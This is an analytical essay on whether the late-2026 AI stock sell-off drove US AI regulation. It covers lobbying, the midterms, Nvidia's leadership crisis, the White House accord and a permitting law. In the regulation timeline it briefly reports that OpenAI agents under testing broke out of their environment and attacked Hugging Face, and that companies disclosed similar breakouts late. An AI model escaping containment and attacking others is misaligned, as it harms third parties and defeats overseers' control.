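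After a bust, an industry's connections to legislators would probably outlast its lobbying money. Truthout's *the libertarian and the lobbyists* describes research by Igan and Mishra, who found that an extra dollar of financial lobbying was almost twice as effective at changing a legislator's position if the lobbyist had a connection to that legislator. A smaller budget spent on connected lobbyists could therefore buy as much influence as a larger one spent on lobbyists without connections. Surviving companies could also hire experienced lobbyists from those that failed.

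### When voters are paying attention

Money tends to matter less once an issue is salient, meaning voters notice and care about it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), after comparing disputes over company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, but that politicians had a reason to defy them once voters took an interest.

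AI had become more salient by the midterms. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The figure in the June poll was much lower, with only 6% ranking AI among their two most important issues. Part of the difference is probably due to how the questions were asked, since a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues. The exit poll is also weak evidence about voters' views on frontier rules because it combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for their effect on electricity bills.

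Some politicians whom the industry's money helped evidently cared more about voters. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in a story carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters much more than pro-AI spending on this issue. Jacquez works for a progressive group that wants this to be true, but Donalds and McAdams had less reason to exaggerate.

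Crypto's recent losses support the same view. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, more than in 2024, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that it "spent big and lost even bigger". Brown, whom crypto money had helped defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Fairshake's formula worked much less well once voters were thinking about technology companies.

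Public attention is less help in stopping a determined minority from blocking legislation. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money didn't reliably win, but that the most common outcome was no change. Many AI companies are content to have no federal law, and 41 senators or one presidential veto can keep it that way. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

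A bust also wouldn't draw public attention to every AI issue. The industry might struggle to resist rules on layoffs or pension losses, but the threshold at which a model needs an outside audit would probably stay obscure, and a few well-connected lobbyists could still decide it.

### Companies that want rules

Some companies may want rules on frontier AI after a bust because the rules would cost their competitors more. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, and health campaigners both supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Philip Morris's main rivals opposed the law, partly because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to take customers from the market leader.

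AI rules could divide the industry in a similar way. Suppose tests, audits and security for a frontier model cost $100 million a year. A developer with $50 billion of revenue would pay 0.2% of it, while one with $1 billion would pay 10%. After a bust, the smaller company would find it harder to borrow the money, and the larger one might welcome a rule that kept new competitors out. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules while its president's money was supporting candidates opposed to restrictions. The company may want the rules for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both.

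A surviving company's support could win a bill the Republican votes it needs, but the company would ask for something in return, most likely a federal law that it had helped write and that preempts state laws. It might also ask Congress to recognise its own safety tests as the standard. Legislators could accept the support and still have an independent agency set the tests, with a threshold high enough to exempt small developers. If they let the survivors write the tests, the bust would leave fewer AI companies, and those companies would have more influence over the rules.

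## How Washington responded to the AI share sell-off of late 2026

Most of the pressure for federal AI rules in 2026 came before AI shares fell. When the Nasdaq set its record on 6 October, members of Congress had already proposed bills on advanced models and data centres, and President Trump had just signed a voluntary accord with the largest developers. The events from July to December are therefore only a partial test of whether falling share prices lead to rules.

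| Date (2026) | Politics and regulation | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's AI agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | A House committee approves a bill on data centres' electricity costs | |
| 7 August | Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI "out of business" | |
| September | OpenAI publishes *The AI Policy Window Is Open*; heads of AI companies urge a slowdown | Asian technology shares fall in mid-September |
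| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | |
| 6 October | | The Nasdaq Composite sets a record |
| October | Trump's AI task force warns developers to report incidents; senators introduce a permitting bill | |
| 2 November | | The Nasdaq-100 enters a correction |
| 3 November | Democrats win Congress; voters in several states back limits on data centres | |
| 4 November | | The Dow rises 3% |
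| 5 November | | The Nasdaq Composite falls 5.5% |
| 8 November | Trump says he doesn't "mind guardrails" | |
| 12 November | The task force recommends relief from cyber liability; Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia | Nvidia loses about $1 trillion in value over the following days |
| Week of 16 November | The Senate passes the permitting bill | |
| 20 November | Reuters reports that securities regulators are examining Nvidia's accounts | The S&P 500 enters a correction |
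| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang after pressure from Trump | Nvidia rises 31% |
| 1 December | The House passes the permitting bill | |
| 3 December | Trump signs the permitting bill | The Nasdaq Composite closes about 10% below its record |

### Demands for rules during the boom

The summer's hacks forced the administration to respond to AI risks. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

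Legislators were also worried about electricity. On 21 July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan measure aimed at stopping data centres from raising household bills, as Davidson reported in *House committee approves data center energy bill* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat used the occasion to call for a nationwide moratorium on new data centres, according to PYMNTS. By early August Congress also had a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry 'Out of Business'* (2026). By October Sanders and Casar were sponsoring their ban on superintelligence.

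In September, OpenAI published an essay titled *The AI Policy Window Is Open* and called for mandatory national rules. The Nasdaq didn't reach its record until weeks later, so OpenAI can't have meant a window opened by falling share prices.

The administration created its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in late September. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, attributed the move to public concern about catastrophic risks that had become too great to ignore. The same concern led to the White House accord of 29 September, which covers outside auditors, safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and action on unintended behaviour by models. Days later the Federal Trade Commission took steps toward legal action over the safety of AI products. In October the task force told developers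 to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so it was unclear which models it covered and who was allowed to see it. "Licensing" may be too strong a word, because Bloomberg described the pre-release testing as voluntary under an executive order from June. But if Conner is right, the year's strictest federal control over frontier models came within days of the market's peak.

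Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile even before the sell-off. On 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but didn't rule out some guardrails, as Duster reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). The next day he said all the country needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 22 September, Johnson's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reported that officials kept citing the danger of Chinese dominance as a reason for fewer rules. Trump signed the accord a week later.

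### Did the elections cause the sell-off?

Several news reports attributed the sell-off of 5 November to politics. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked it to voters' support for limits on data centres. Reuters, carried by Vesti.bg in *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, reported that the Democrats' victory had increased investors' fears of tighter rules that would slow the industry, including data-centre construction.

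The pattern of losses fits this explanation fairly well. Stanciuc found that companies that depend on AI construction lost the most. The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell between 2% and 4%. There was no obvious alternative explanation in the day's economic news. Fewer Americans had claimed unemployment benefits, productivity had grown faster than economists expected, and the interest rate on ten-year government debt fell slightly.

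The timing fits less well. Investors knew on 4 November that Democrats had won, and that day the Dow had its best post-midterm day since 1982. They may have needed a day to study the local votes, or may first have welcomed the end of the uncertainty. But the Nasdaq-100 had already entered a correction on 2 November, before anybody had counted a vote. Some investors could have been anticipating the result, though they also had inflation and disappointing earnings to worry about.

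The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that fear of regulation was the only cause. If an election raises the probability of a law by *q*, and the law would reduce the value of shares by a fraction *L*, share prices should fall by about *q* × *L*. The Nasdaq-100 fell by 6.4% on 5 November. If the election had raised the probability of strict federal rules by 10 percentage points, those rules would have to destroy 64% of the index's value to explain the whole fall. With a rise of 30 points, they would still have to destroy 21%, and even that rise seems high because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. State limits on data centres were more certain, but they affect fewer projects. Fear of regulation probably contributed to the sell-off without causing all of it.

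The policy-window argument assumes that prices fall first, which weakens the industry and makes legislators willing to act. For at least part of the 2026 sell-off, the order was reversed. AI incidents and electricity bills made voters hostile to AI, voters elected a Congress that is more likely to regulate it, and some investors sold as a result. The same public hostility could have caused both part of the crash and any frontier AI law that Congress passes in 2027, although people will be tempted to credit the crash for the law.

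Government decisions moved prices again later in the month. Chip shares led the losses on 20 November partly because investors feared tighter federal limits on chip exports, according to CBS News. Three days later, Trump's intervention at Nvidia helped produce the largest one-day gain in market value that any US company had recorded. For much of November, federal policy affected share prices at least as clearly as the sell-off affected policy.

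### Guardrails and cyber liability

On 8 November, three days after the sell-off, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. He added that he didn't want rules to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He had taken nearly the same position in September, before the sell-off and the election losses, which suggests he wasn't conceding to either. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also quote him as saying that his administration wouldn't "allow" any "robust regulation" of AI, which is consistent with accepting some rules as long as they are weak.

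The task force met on 12 November, and reports differ on which companies it wanted to help. According to an administration statement reported by CNA, officials discussed how companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power suppliers, could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described a recommendation that regulators not punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The task force reasoned that protections that were recently reasonable may no longer be enough. But Bloomberg reported that officials wanted to encourage AI companies themselves to report serious incidents.

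Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the newsletter, the task force asked agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

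Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say the measure protects AI developers from having to pay damages for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and they treat it as part of a covert bailout. The other accounts don't support so broad a claim. The task force advised agencies on their own enforcement, and an agency's decision not to fine a company doesn't stop a victim from suing. Most accounts also describe relief for companies that AI has attacked. A developer could still benefit if it reported a breach of its own systems or if an agency interpreted the recommendation broadly. Several developers had disclosed breakouts late, so a promise of leniency might speed up their reports, but it would also remove a reason to prevent breakouts.

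Bloomberg saw a change of approach, because the same task force had threatened developers with consequences a month earlier. The change came a week after the sell-off, which fits the prediction that a downturn brings lighter rules. But officials said they made it because they needed information about attacks, and nobody has produced evidence that share prices influenced them. At the same meeting, Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, reported progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said more companies might join the accord. The administration kept its voluntary approach through the fall in share prices but put less emphasis on penalties.

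### Nvidia

In the government's most dramatic intervention, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors of Nvidia, the largest company in the S&P 500's AI boom, to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of events. In late October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected one of Huang's contacts of working for China. The contact was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back, but after the pressure from Trump and Vance, it had reinstated him by 23 November.

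Common Dreams (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose by over 31% that Monday, adding $952 billion to the company's value, and that Trump's Nvidia holdings gained up to $15 million. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, said that Huang and Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail". Axios called the intervention a de facto bailout of the AI industry, and one of its sources said people close to the president had seen it that way too.

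An essay in Hindustan Times also calls it a bailout, but of one man. It notes that the falls before Huang's return had only brought the market back to about its level at the start of the year, and that Anthropic had completed its record share offering while he was away. When CNBC asked Trump about his terms for intervening in companies, he replied, "It's touch. It's feel." The essay argues that an executive who expects to need such help has a reason to make himself indispensable. This is the moral hazard that Casey and Posner worry about, applied to a company's leadership rather than its debts. It could affect frontier developers, whose founders also have great personal influence over investors.

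Trump's intervention wasn't a bailout by Block's definition, because Nvidia was in no danger of failing. Horowitz puts its latest quarterly profit at $65.3 billion. The government also spent no public money and, as far as is known, waived no rule. But Trump stepped in during an ordinary correction, on behalf of a company his own officials had reason to investigate. That supports the view that government will protect AI companies in a downturn. The intervention did less for the rest of the industry. Hindustan Times reports that share prices soon resumed their fall and the cost of insuring AI-related bonds against default kept rising.

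According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Horowitz, Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board. After Huang's return, Trump raised the idea of a federal stake in the company, but the government had not bought one by early December.

Other parts of the government became stricter with Nvidia. Reuters reported on 20 November that the SEC had begun "scrutinizing potential accounting issues" at the company, and the shares fell more than 12%, according to Common Dreams. The SEC hadn't accused Nvidia of anything. Circular financing deals would give the SEC a lot to examine. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 such deals since 2023, which combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

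This resembles the early stage of the dot-com pattern, when officials looked for problems in company accounts. It also contrasts with the SEC's approach during the boom. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that the agency signalled in the summer that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and six other companies to a list that restricts their access to US technology. Lau and colleagues attribute the pressure for these controls to the scandal. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. Members of both parties then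 tried to add stricter export rules to the annual defence bill. One proposal was to permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting them remotely.

Export limits on chips were the closest Washington came that autumn to a binding frontier AI rule, because they determine who can train the largest models. However, they restrict Chinese developers and impose no safety duties on American ones. As with WorldCom in 2002, a scandal involving the bill's subject moved Congress more than the market's losses did.

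### The permitting act

Congress passed one large law that affects AI while prices were falling, and it makes construction easier. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act runs to more than 400 pages and changes how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects. Its sponsors were two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, and two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* describes its main provisions:

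- In most cases, an agency must decide on a project within 120 days of completing its environmental review.
- Opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits against an approval.
- Agencies can generally revoke or change an existing permit only in cases such as fraud, a violation of law, or an immediate threat to health, safety or the environment.
- Federal energy regulators must revise their pricing so that data centres pay their share of existing power grids and the extra cost of serving them.
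- The same regulators gain more power to approve power lines between states.

The Senate passed the permitting reform bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33, and the House passed it by 249 to 176. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for it, while 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Trump signed it on 3 December. The administration promised faster permits, lower costs and more jobs in a White House fact sheet, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

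Supporters mostly argued for the act on energy grounds. The leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of moderate House Democrats, said it would lower electricity prices, create over 100,000 union jobs and put the "toughest restrictions" yet on data centres. Representative Ritchie Torres said permits had been easier to get for natural gas than for renewable energy since 2005, and would remain so without the act, as Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026) reported. Unions, clean-energy companies and fossil-fuel groups supported the act, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

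Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer object that the act doesn't make data centre developers pay in advance for new power lines and plants. Utilities need only get "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover the cost from the data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a data centre's connection and plans to recover $50 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. If the owner fails after four years, having paid $200 million, and the assurances cover another $300 million, the utility is still $500 million short. It would then have to find a new user for the connection or charge its other customers. The risk of such a shortfall will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "reasonable".

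That is a good criticism of the act, but it doesn't make the act a bailout. The senators introduced the bill in October, after years of negotiations and before most of the fall in share prices. The payment rules also follow ideas from the boom. In March, The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) asked AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centres needed, and the House committee approved its electricity bill in July. The elections explain the hurry in November better than share prices do. Democratic opponents wanted to wait until January, when their party would have the majority and could negotiate a better deal, so Republicans had a strong reason to finish before then.

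The act could still matter a good deal to frontier AI governance because it limits the revoking of permits. Some Democrats objected that these limits bind future administrations. The limits could make it harder for a later president to slow frontier training by stopping a power plant or data centre that already had a federal permit. Unless the danger was immediate or the company had broken the law, that president would probably need Congress to act, or would have to regulate the training itself.

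### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to run investigations and pass bills in the House, but they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more House members. The election gave supporters of AI rules much more power over the agenda than over the final text of a law.

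The main frontier bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. Her new version would:

- preempt only those state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one;
- require developers to report more safety incidents;
- require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

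The last of these would cover research inside a company, which rules on finished products don't. If Trahan dropped Obernolte, she could write a stricter bill and pass it in the House. But the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so she might have to weaken it again. Her approach to preemption would leave the states much more power than Anthropic's leaked draft bill would.

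Legislators also disagree about which committees should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, hadn't ruled out a special House committee on AI, but in November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own powers. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Such disputes over jurisdiction are ordinary, but they could use up months of a short policy window.

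House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and quickly investigate AI malfunctions. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan that includes mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the release of a catastrophically risky model. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal stream was fuller in December than in July. Lau and colleagues connect the new activity with the elections and the chip scandal, not with investors' losses.

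The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon approve and supervise organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Both states adopted these measures before any crash.

### The three premises so far

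The premise that a bust lengthens AI timelines has not yet been tested. Share prices fell and some borrowers paid more for credit, but the largest companies still planned to spend more on data centres in 2027. Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn, but for security reasons. The permitting act could also work against a slowdown, since it is meant to get power plants and data centres built faster.

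There is little evidence so far that a bust weakens lobbying. The first spending reports are not out yet, but access to the White House clearly survived, because the president personally helped Nvidia's chief executive get his job back. Nvidia did lose influence in Congress. Leaders of both parties supported new chip restrictions, and Schumer promised to investigate the company. Nvidia responded by looking for Democratic lobbyists and lawyers and by announcing new measures to keep its chips out of the wrong hands. The scandal and the election contributed more to its loss of influence than the lower share price did.

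The third premise, that a bust creates an appetite for rules, has at best weak support. The appetite for rules on frontier AI was strong in the autumn, but it already had been in September. After prices began to fall, the federal government tightened chip exports, examined one company's accounts, recommended lighter enforcement on cyberattacks and made construction easier. Congress passed no frontier safety law, and no legislator who had opposed such a law is publicly known to have changed sides because of the market.

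This evidence is limited. Only about eight weeks passed between the Nasdaq's record and the signing of the permitting act, whereas Congress took 28 months after the dot-com peak to pass Sarbanes-Oxley and 22 months after Lehman's failure to pass Dodd-Frank. The fall was also a correction, without the failures and layoffs of a bust, and it happened under a president with unusually close ties to the industry and a Congress in its last weeks. The elections, the Nvidia scandal and the sell-off came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

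The new Congress will provide better evidence if prices stay low. It would be informative if Republicans who opposed mandatory audits in the summer of 2026 voted for them after a long slump, particularly if no new AI incident had happened in the meantime. A frontier law in 2027 wouldn't prove much by itself, because many people would have supported it without a crash.
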